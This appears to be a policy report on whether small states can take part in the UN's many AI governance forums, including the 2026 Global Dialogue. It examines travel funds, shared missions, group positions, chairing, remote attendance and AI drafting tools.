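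Governments and other participants also sent the Dialogue about 1,500 written contributions, which the United Nations posts on the Dialogue's website. Sorting them by country would show whether governments that missed the plenary sent their views in writing instead. Even so, one submission among 1,500 may have little effect unless the co-chairs are already looking for the idea it contains.

### What small states asked for

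None of the 56 speakers in the government plenaries complained that there were too many AI meetings. About half of the 18 small states called for more computing power, infrastructure, data or skills, either for themselves or for developing countries. Botswana named poor digital infrastructure and a lack of skills as its main constraints. Namibia suggested regional AI hubs and perhaps a fund for developing states. The Maldives, with about half a million people spread over many islands, wanted long-term help with skills and basic data systems. Estonia, Luxembourg, Switzerland, Singapore and Ireland talked more about trust, human rights and the safety of AI systems. Priorities differed between richer and poorer countries, with small states in both groups.

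Several speakers complained of fragmentation, but they meant different things by it. Algeria cited scattered international efforts as a reason to treat the UN as the most legitimate forum. Rwanda's minister was concerned about companies facing different rules in every African market, and Thailand's about incompatible standards. Among the small states, Ireland called on governments to address fragmentation in global AI governance. None of these speakers mentioned the staff time needed to take part in many forums.

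The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) follows the same pattern. The centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, described AI governance as fragmented and wanted the UN to bring the various processes closer together, but fewer meetings was not among its seven priorities. Those were data control, finance, skills, technology transfer, open-source AI, compatible rules and a real part in setting standards.

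The plenary speeches do not show that the number of meetings is unimportant. Most of the speakers were digital ministers, who do not run the missions that have to cover the meetings. In a four-minute speech, a request for computing power might attract donor money, while a complaint about the calendar would not. The countries with the fewest staff may also have been absent or still waiting to speak when the list closed. The consultations on the programme were a better place for such complaints, and the G77 raised them there.

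Most of the requests also concerned the benefits of AI, not the writing of rules. More data centres and reliable electricity would help Botswana use AI in schools and clinics, but would not help its diplomats amend a draft. Skills would help with both, because the same expert can advise a health ministry and read a technical standard. Lesotho's deputy prime minister said that countries without technical expertise and institutions cannot take a meaningful part in shaping global AI governance. El Salvador's ambassador, opening the Dialogue as co-chair, said that effective participation takes "much more than just being here in a room".

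In New York, the G77 had drawn the same link between expertise and rules. On 13 May, it asked for a larger part in technical discussions and standard-setting, and warned against standards that many countries could not implement. On 8 May, it had concentrated on data, computing power, finance and technology transfer, and had praised how the co-chairs organised that consultation. The group seems to treat clashing meetings as a practical problem that organisers can solve, and the lack of skills and money as the larger problem.

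Outside advisers can make up for some missing expertise, as they did for Vanuatu, but they also have limited budgets. The Centre for Communication Governance reminded the Dialogue's organisers that civil society and academic groups from poorer countries have little money for such processes.

Help from the UN is also spread across many bodies. At the Dialogue, a UNESCO official reported that a review had found 623 AI initiatives run by 66 UN bodies, and that only 87 of the initiatives involved more than one body. A ministry with a single AI officer could spend weeks working out which initiatives to apply to. The UN has put them into a searchable online catalogue, which should make this quicker.

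### Proposals for still more forums

Some small states used the Dialogue to announce new initiatives. Bahrain said it was leading early work, with the intergovernmental Digital Cooperation Organization, on a study for a global AI treaty. Qatar announced a worldwide coalition on AI, and a speaker from Kyrgyzstan's state-backed technology park launched an alliance of small nations to share data, infrastructure and expertise. Some small countries are therefore adding to the number of forums themselves, presumably because they expect more influence in a group they helped to found.

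The UN Secretary-General called for a pledge on child safety and promised recommendations on a Global Fund for AI. UNESCO's head said the agency was starting to consider a new global agreement to protect children and young people from the risks of AI and digital technology. If UNESCO's members decide to write it, diplomats will again negotiate AI text at UNESCO.

Some of these ideas may never lead to a meeting. The child safety pledge is aimed mainly at companies, and a small government could benefit from it without negotiating anything. But a treaty or a new UNESCO agreement would take years of line-by-line negotiation.

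### What reached the Co-Chairs' Summary

The two co-chairs published their summary after the meeting. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces its four areas of emerging agreement:

- AI can bring large benefits if governments weigh them against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
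- Governments must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and existing initiatives should become more coherent and complementary.

The second area closely matches what the G77 and most speakers from poorer countries had asked for. This suggests that developing countries can get their main concern into a UN text, at least when two sympathetic co-chairs write it and no vote is needed. The fourth area deals with the number of initiatives. It favours better coordination between them but does not call for fewer.

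The summary does not oblige anyone to pay for computing power or training. Those decisions belong to the few governments and companies that have the money and the chips. In Geneva, the American representative promised to share American AI with partner countries and expected this to create opportunities for bilateral diplomacy. China's minister offered projects for developing countries, partly through a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, on whose behalf Zambia had spoken that morning. A small state may therefore gain more from a good relationship with Washington or Beijing than from a sentence in the summary, which fits the market-power explanation.

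### Figures that nobody has published

Nobody has published how many delegates each country sends to the AI forums, which would be the most basic test of whether small delegations are overstretched. The climate talks publish lists of participants, which Klöck and Castro were able to use. The public figures for the Global Dialogue are only totals, and many of its 163 delegations could have had just one member. The total of about 170 countries at the ITU's 2025 event is even less useful, because it covers participants from companies and universities as well as governments.

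There is also no count of how often each country speaks across the AI forums, no record of how many governments asked to speak in Geneva but did not get the chance, and no public record of who proposed which words in the Assembly's AI resolutions. Standards bodies are only slightly more open. ISO lists the countries that take part in its AI committee, but the list does not show whether their engineers attend or draft anything. So nobody can yet repeat for AI what Arias did for the General Assembly's agenda, although leaders' speeches to the Assembly are public and could provide half of the comparison.

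As a small test, researchers could already use the UN's transcripts to list which countries spoke in each of the Dialogue's four thematic discussions. If clashes limit small delegations, the transcripts should show them speaking in only one discussion of each overlapping pair and larger delegations speaking in both. A government may have had nothing to add on a subject, so the comparison would work best for countries that had sent written submissions on both.

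The second session, in May 2027, could be a better test if its co-chairs hold the four discussions one after another. More small states should then take part in all of them. But the session will be in New York, where every small island state has a mission, and the location alone should bring in more of them. To separate the two effects, researchers could look at small states with missions in both cities. These states would have had little trouble reaching either session, so an increase in their contributions would more likely come from the timetable.

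## Attempts to make participation cheaper, and what they achieved

Running the Dialogue's discussions one after another, as the G77 asked, would be a cheap way to help small delegations. Governments, UN bodies and charities have also paid for travel, subsidised offices and trained diplomats. Small states have saved staff time by negotiating in groups and gained influence by chairing. The organisers of these schemes usually count the people they helped but seldom check whether those people changed a text.

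### Travel funds

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) notes that the UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget. In resolution 79/325, the General Assembly only encouraged governments, companies, foundations and other donors to pay for travel by people from developing countries. The UN has to make these voluntary contributions public.

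The UN's Digital Cooperation Fund planned to pay for "a limited number" of participants, according to its *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). Donors had promised the fund $8.6 million by March 2026, but that covers all its work since 2023, from open-source software to digital public services. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue lists four contributors to travel in 2026: the ASEAN Foundation, Slovakia's foreign ministry and two German political foundations, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and the Heinrich Böll Foundation. Slovakia, the only government among them, is itself a small state. The FAQ does not give the amounts or the number of people who travelled.

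At least some of the support went to people who do not negotiate for governments. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's Global Majority AI Fellowship covered flights and up to three nights in Geneva for civil society experts from the Global South. These experts may advise a delegation, but they cannot represent a country that has no delegate there.

The UN climate talks have a much larger fund for the same purpose that has also run short. The climate secretariat budgeted €13.5 million for delegates' participation in 2024 and 2025 but spent only €8.8 million, or 65%, according to the UNFCCC's *Budget performance for the biennium 2024–2025 as at 31 December 2025* (2026). Over the same period it spent its whole core budget, which every party is supposed to pay into. In March 2024 the secretariat had to appeal urgently to rich countries for money. Britain and Germany gave €1.5 million, which let it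 support delegates at the June session, The Japan Times (2024) reported. Australia, Germany and Austria gave $1.9 million in the first half of 2026, according to the UNFCCC (2026). That is well under half of the fund's average annual spending in 2024 and 2025.

A delegation that depends on such a fund may not know until shortly before a session whether it can attend. This makes it hard to prepare, even if the money arrives.

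Donors could easily afford to send small states' officials to AI meetings if they thought it mattered. Suppose a flight and a few nights in Geneva cost $6,000 per person. Sending one official from each of the 39 small island developing states would then cost about $234,000, roughly an eighth of what the climate fund received in those six months.

Travel money would not have helped with the Dialogue's early consultations, though. The first took place in New York, where nearly every country has a mission. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), a summary of a meeting of diplomats and experts, reports that more than 40 countries participated in the early consultations. If that figure includes every country that attended, most UN members did not take part.

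Organisers of the UN cybersecurity talks choose whom to support more narrowly. A new permanent forum held its first plenary in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. *Invitation for Transmittal of Nominations for Sponsorship* (2026), from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, offered flights, accommodation and a daily allowance, and let each state nominate one official. Nominees had to work on cybersecurity in their capital and have direct experience of their country's UN work on it. Least developed, landlocked and small island countries had priority.

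Bringing an official from the capital gives a mission a specialist for a week, which probably helps more than a second generalist would. But a country without a specialist has nobody to nominate, and a ministry with only one sends away the person who answers the mission's questions. The meetings were also close together, so a ministry whose only digital expert covered both AI and cybersecurity would have needed that person in Geneva, Shanghai and New York within 19 days.

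A separate fellowship, which brings women diplomats to the cyber talks, paid for 30 to 35 of them to attend a session in February 2020, according to the Cyber Policy Portal's *Extending the Women in International Peace and Security in Cyberspace Fellowship Program*. EU Cyber Direct's *Good Cyber Story* reports that women made 42% of all statements at that session, and that 54% of delegations had at least one woman in a speaking role. This is one of the few travel schemes with a measured result, but the result concerns gender balance, which was the aim. The figures do not separate fellows from other women, or small delegations from large ones.

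The fellowship has since supported more than 120 women from 55 underrepresented, small and developing states, according to GFCE's *Women in International Security and Cyberspace Fellowship*. In summer 2025, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, gave 40 fellows four days of training in New York (UNIDIR (2025)). The institute runs a similar programme for AI, and in June 2026 it taught 33 women diplomats from 32 countries and one regional organisation for a week in Geneva (UNIDIR (2026)). That course focused on peace and security, so it prepares diplomats for the talks on military AI more than for the Dialogue.

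Researchers could use the cyber talks to test whether such support increases what small states contribute, because the UN posts countries' statements and working papers online. They could count how many papers each fellow's country submitted before and after it joined the programme.

### Shared offices

The Commonwealth Secretariat rents subsidised office space to small member states, which lowers the cost of keeping a permanent mission all year, whereas a travel grant pays for one meeting. It opened a joint office in New York in 1983 and one in Geneva in January 2011. The first tenants in Geneva were the Maldives, the Bahamas, Solomon Islands, Seychelles and the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States, according to *New Commonwealth office to open in Geneva* (Commonwealth Secretariat, 2011). Visiting delegations from small states can also use the office's business centre, which should help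 governments that only fly in for a conference.

In Genève internationale's *Interview with Anuja De Silva* (2013), the head of the Geneva office expected the Gambia and Vanuatu to move in and had heard from Belize, Malawi, Papua New Guinea and Tonga. The Commonwealth then had 54 members, 32 of which had a presence in Geneva. Ten years later, more than a third of small island developing states still had no mission there, so cheaper rent was evidently not enough for many. Some could not use the office because they do not belong to the Commonwealth. For the others, the main obstacle was probably the cost of diplomats, whose salaries the subsidy does not cover.

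The evidence of the office's benefits is mostly testimony. Ambassadors told the Commonwealth Secretariat that the office gave them a voice on the world stage (*Spotlight on Geneva*, 2017), but they said so just before its annual meeting and, as tenants, had little reason to criticise their subsidy. The Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative's *Commonwealth Small States at the UN Human Rights Council* reports that only four of the Commonwealth's 32 small states had ever served on the Council, compared with 15 of its 20 larger members, which the organisation blames on a lack of capacity. However, the count starts in 2006, when the Council first met, several years before the Geneva office opened, so it is a poor test of the office's effect.

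Small states may benefit more from sharing staff than from sharing rent. The British government paid for four advisers in the Geneva office, two on trade and two on human rights, whom several small states could consult (Commonwealth Secretariat's *Human rights and trade support set to expand for small states*). An AI adviser could work the same way, and Geneva would be a sensible base because the ITU is there and the Dialogue returns every second year.

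The eastern Caribbean states go further and share an ambassador. Their joint mission is in the Commonwealth's Geneva office, and its head is titled permanent observer, according to The Voice's *Commonwealth Secretary-General Visits OECS Geneva Mission* (2022). An observer can attend meetings and report to several capitals at once, but cannot vote. In 2013 the Pacific Islands Forum, a regional organisation, also had a Geneva office that served small Pacific states. Even so, no island state from either region spoke in the Dialogue's government plenaries. Ministers spoke before ambassadors there, so a shared ambassador would not have helped much.

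### Shared positions

Negotiating in groups saves governments staff because one official can speak for many of them, as an official from Uruguay did for the G77. But each member gives up some control over what that official says.

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy of July 2024 gives African governments a common text on AI to start from. It covers skills, infrastructure, government and business cooperation, and risks, including some that European texts stress less, such as pollution and the erosion of African languages and knowledge. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* reports that about 13 African countries had their own AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025. For the other forty or so, the continental strategy may be the nearest thing to a national position, and a diplomat without instructions from home can safely cite it.

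The strategy is not binding, and governments do not always act on it together. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* argues that African states will keep negotiating individually with the big regulatory powers until they treat the strategy as a common baseline. The think tank wanted African delegations to arrive in Geneva with a coordinated position based on the strategy. It also warned that outside powers can divide African governments by offering incentives to some of them. Poor countries find it hard to refuse an offer such as a data centre, because African states as a group cannot promise them one.

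A group can only ask for what its members agree on. The G77 includes both Singapore, whose minister could speak in Geneva about testing AI systems, and countries whose most urgent need is reliable electricity. A poorer member with an unusual concern, such as AI translation that works badly in its language, has to persuade the group to mention it or send someone to raise it separately.

The members with the most experts tend to dominate a group, so a small state that wants to influence the group's position has to attend its internal meetings. Negotiating as a group therefore moves part of the workload to those meetings. A member that later contradicts the shared position in public weakens the group and may lose its partners' support on other subjects.

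Members are likely to keep more control in groups whose interests are similar. The small islands' common interest in limiting sea level rise explains much of their success in the climate talks, but it does not extend to AI. Tuvalu and Singapore both belong to the Alliance of Small Island States, but they have very little in common as users or makers of AI. A smaller group of similar countries, such as the eastern Caribbean states, would probably find it easier to agree on something specific about AI, but it would have far fewer votes.

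### Chairing

A chair does not need a large delegation, and small states have held most of the chairing posts in the UN's AI talks.

| Task | Chairs | Period | What they had to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding resolution | Costa Rica and Spain | November 2024 to August 2025 | A text that the whole Assembly would accept |
| 2026 Dialogue | El Salvador and Estonia | 31 October 2025 to 8 September 2026 | A programme and an 18-page summary |
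| 2027 Dialogue | Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea | From 16 October 2026 | A programme, a summary and "common understandings" among governments |

Costa Rica and Spain had the most freedom at the start. The Assembly's president asked their ambassadors to lead the talks in November 2024, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). The ambassadors consulted other governments and published a paper on the main elements in February 2025 and a zero draft in March. Four revisions followed between May and July.

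A chair can write the first draft and propose compromises, but has to remove whatever would prevent agreement. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) traces how the plan for a negotiated outcome became weaker. The third revision provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which governments disputed. The fourth replaced the resolution with a declaration. The final text only requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to hold consultations to agree on common understandings.

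El Salvador and Estonia, the co-chairs of the Dialogue, write a summary that governments do not negotiate, so no government can strike out a sentence. But the Assembly has fixed the Dialogue's length, its main elements and the cities where it meets, and the co-chairs must keep to the seven subjects listed in the resolution. They arranged these subjects into four discussions.

The chairs also chose who would lead the sessions. In a letter of 8 June (United Nations, 2026), they reported 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations. They chose four governments, three of them from small states (Gabon, Trinidad and Tobago, and Costa Rica) and the fourth from Spain. Each worked with a partner from a company or a non-governmental organisation. The co-leads helped to settle their session's programme, opened the session and recorded the main points. Trinidad and Tobago's minister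 for AI therefore had a formal role in Geneva. Chairs from small states can evidently help other small states to get such roles.

Chairing takes a lot of time. El Salvador's and Estonia's ambassadors chaired the Dialogue for more than ten months. They held consultations on several continents, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), and the Dialogue received 1,532 written submissions. Staff from the ITU, UNESCO and two UN offices did much of the organising. Even so, an ambassador who spent one day a week on the task would use about 45 working days, or a tenth of a two-diplomat mission's working year.

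Chairs are also supposed to be neutral, so an ambassador who chairs cannot easily argue for national positions. Governments can send someone else to do that, though a very small one may have nobody else to send. In Geneva, Estonia's president and El Salvador's vice-president were among the first speakers while their ambassadors co-chaired.

The next co-chairs, Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder task than their predecessors and less time. They have six and a half months between their appointment and the May 2027 session, compared with just over eight for their predecessors. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) expects the way they reach the common understandings to set a precedent for what the Dialogue can become. Governments still disagree on its scope and on which institutions AI needs, and the co-chairs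 cannot overrule anyone. South Korea has a much larger foreign service than Saint Kitts and Nevis and can presumably take on more of the work. Such pairings are likely because one co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

This remedy can help only a few countries at a time. The Dialogue has two co-chairs a year, so even if both always came from the Forum of Small States, it would take 54 years for each of its 108 members to have a turn. In practice, presidents of the Assembly tend to choose ambassadors they trust, which favours missions that already work well.

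### Fewer or better-linked forums

The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue alongside existing meetings, which saved flights to Geneva in 2026. In 2027 the Dialogue will meet back to back with a UN forum on science and technology in New York. Pairing the meetings does not save staff time, because one person still has to prepare for each event. Delegates in Geneva also had to register separately for the Dialogue and the ITU summit.

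A more ambitious idea is to connect the forums. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described the Dialogue at a briefing as a "dialogue of dialogues", in which governments and experts would exchange what they had learned elsewhere. Estonia's ambassador said at the same briefing that the aim was to connect existing initiatives without duplicating them. The OECD (2026), which has an interest in preserving its own AI principles, also asked the Dialogue to avoid duplication.

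In Geneva, the phrase became the title of a 90-minute plenary on the second afternoon, where panellists reflected on the previous sessions. The UN also opened an online Partnerships Hub listing more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives. Neither replaced a meeting, and the hub adds to the reading for a ministry with one AI officer.

In *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the British think tank Chatham House sees more potential in the idea. It wants the UN to link smaller coalitions that share computing power or develop common standards, and suggests holding their meetings alongside the ITU's summit to save resources. It also warns that the approach could cause further fragmentation if governments handle it badly. Each coalition would need its own meetings, and small states would again have to choose among them.

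One part of the plan could reduce the work directly. Costa Rica proposed in Geneva that governments agree by 2027 on a minimum set of common tools, such as shared terms, comparable risk categories and the same format for reporting incidents. Officials could learn these once and then read texts from several forums more quickly. The officer in the earlier example, who has 450 hours a year, could contribute to three forums instead of two if following each one took 70 hours instead of 120. But governments would first have to negotiate the common terms, and the officer would have to find time for those negotiations.

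Governments have merged AI forums once, in 2024, when the Global Partnership on AI joined the OECD's AI work. A small state such as Slovenia, which belonged to both, now deals with one organisation. It is less clear how much time this saves, because the Partnership still has its own council and steering group. States that belonged to neither gained nothing, and would still have to meet the Partnership's conditions to join.

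Merging forums can also close one that suits small states, as AOSIS feared would happen to the UN session reserved for small islands. In AI, ending the Dialogue at the review of the Global Digital Compact would spare every mission two days of meetings a year and several consultations. But it would also remove the AI forum where small states most often serve as chair, while the G7 and the OECD carried on without most of them. Chatham House notes that a new Secretary-General could not abolish the Dialogue on their own, but could give it a lower priority.

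Closing a forum helps a small delegation only if its work stops or moves somewhere the delegation can take part. It helps most when the closed forum duplicated another with the same members, as is partly true of the ITU's AI Governance Dialogue and the UN's Global Dialogue.

### Remote attendance

Online meetings could in principle remove travel costs and let specialists join from the capital. For these reasons, diplomats at the United Nations Foundation's meeting called for hybrid formats, with some people in the room and others online. Camelli and de Mooij made the same recommendation. After Geneva, a group of civil society coalitions asked for online consultations to continue and for help with visas, which can be an obstacle even for travellers with funding (CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*).

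The preparations for the 2026 Dialogue included virtual consultations. The United Nations' FAQ gives the number of written submissions but not the number of governments that joined online, so it is unclear whether the virtual format brought in countries that would otherwise have been absent.

The cyber fellowship had to move online when the pandemic began in 2020. Its donors then worked on an expanded programme, and by 2025 fellows were training in New York again. The organisers apparently thought attending in person was worth the airfare. Much of what a delegate gains from travelling, such as meeting colleagues and hearing which compromise is likely, happens off camera, outside the formal session.

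Time zones are a further obstacle, especially for Pacific states. A 10:00 meeting in New York in July starts at 02:00 the next day in Tuvalu. Geneva is easier, since 10:00 there is 20:00 in Tuvalu, but the Dialogue's second day ended at 18:30, which was 04:30 the next day in Tuvalu. For officials in Saint Kitts and Nevis, a 10:00 session in Geneva starts at 04:00.

Remote attendance should work best for short consultations on a text that everyone has read, and for hearings where each government speaks once. It suits line-by-line negotiation less well, because delegates often settle the wording in small groups during breaks. A mission could combine in-person and remote attendance, with its diplomat in the room and its one specialist available by phone from the capital. This needs no new UN rules, but the specialist may have to work at night because of the time difference.

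### AI tools for reading and drafting

AI models can summarise and translate long documents, compare drafts and suggest amendments, all tasks that small missions struggle to find time for. The founding resolution, for instance, went through a zero draft and four revisions in four months. A model can list every change between two versions in about a minute, including the change from a resolution to a declaration. It cannot identify which government asked for that change, or what that government would accept instead, unless somebody has written this down, which people usually don't do in informal consultations.

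The tools should therefore help most in the early stages, when a state can contribute in writing, and least in the final bargaining. They could also make written contributions less valuable, because if any government or organisation can produce a competent one in an hour, the co-chairs may receive many more than 1,532 submissions and give each less attention.

Diplomats already have some specialised tools. Digital Watch offers its readers a chatbot on AI and digital diplomacy, and the UN's machine-made transcripts of the Dialogue help those who missed a session. But the transcripts contain errors. Within a few minutes of the second afternoon, WSIS+20, the review of a UN summit, appears as "WCIS+20", "WISSAS" and "WISSS+20". Newcomers who search for the correct name will miss those passages, though readers who know the subject will guess what the speakers meant. A model that summarises the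 transcript may repeat such mistakes or hide them.

To learn whether AI tools increase a small delegation's contribution, researchers would need to compare similar missions with and without the tools, counting the proposals each made and how much of its wording survived in the final text. The number of documents a mission summarised would be a poor substitute because, like attendance at a training course, it doesn't measure what the mission contributed.

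Most of the leading AI models come from companies in the United States and China, the two countries whose governments are most at odds over AI rules. A ministry that asks one of these models to assess an American or Chinese proposal may get a slanted answer and may reveal its negotiating position to a foreign company. African, Caribbean and Pacific negotiators faced a similar risk when they relied on the EU for information about their trade talks with it.
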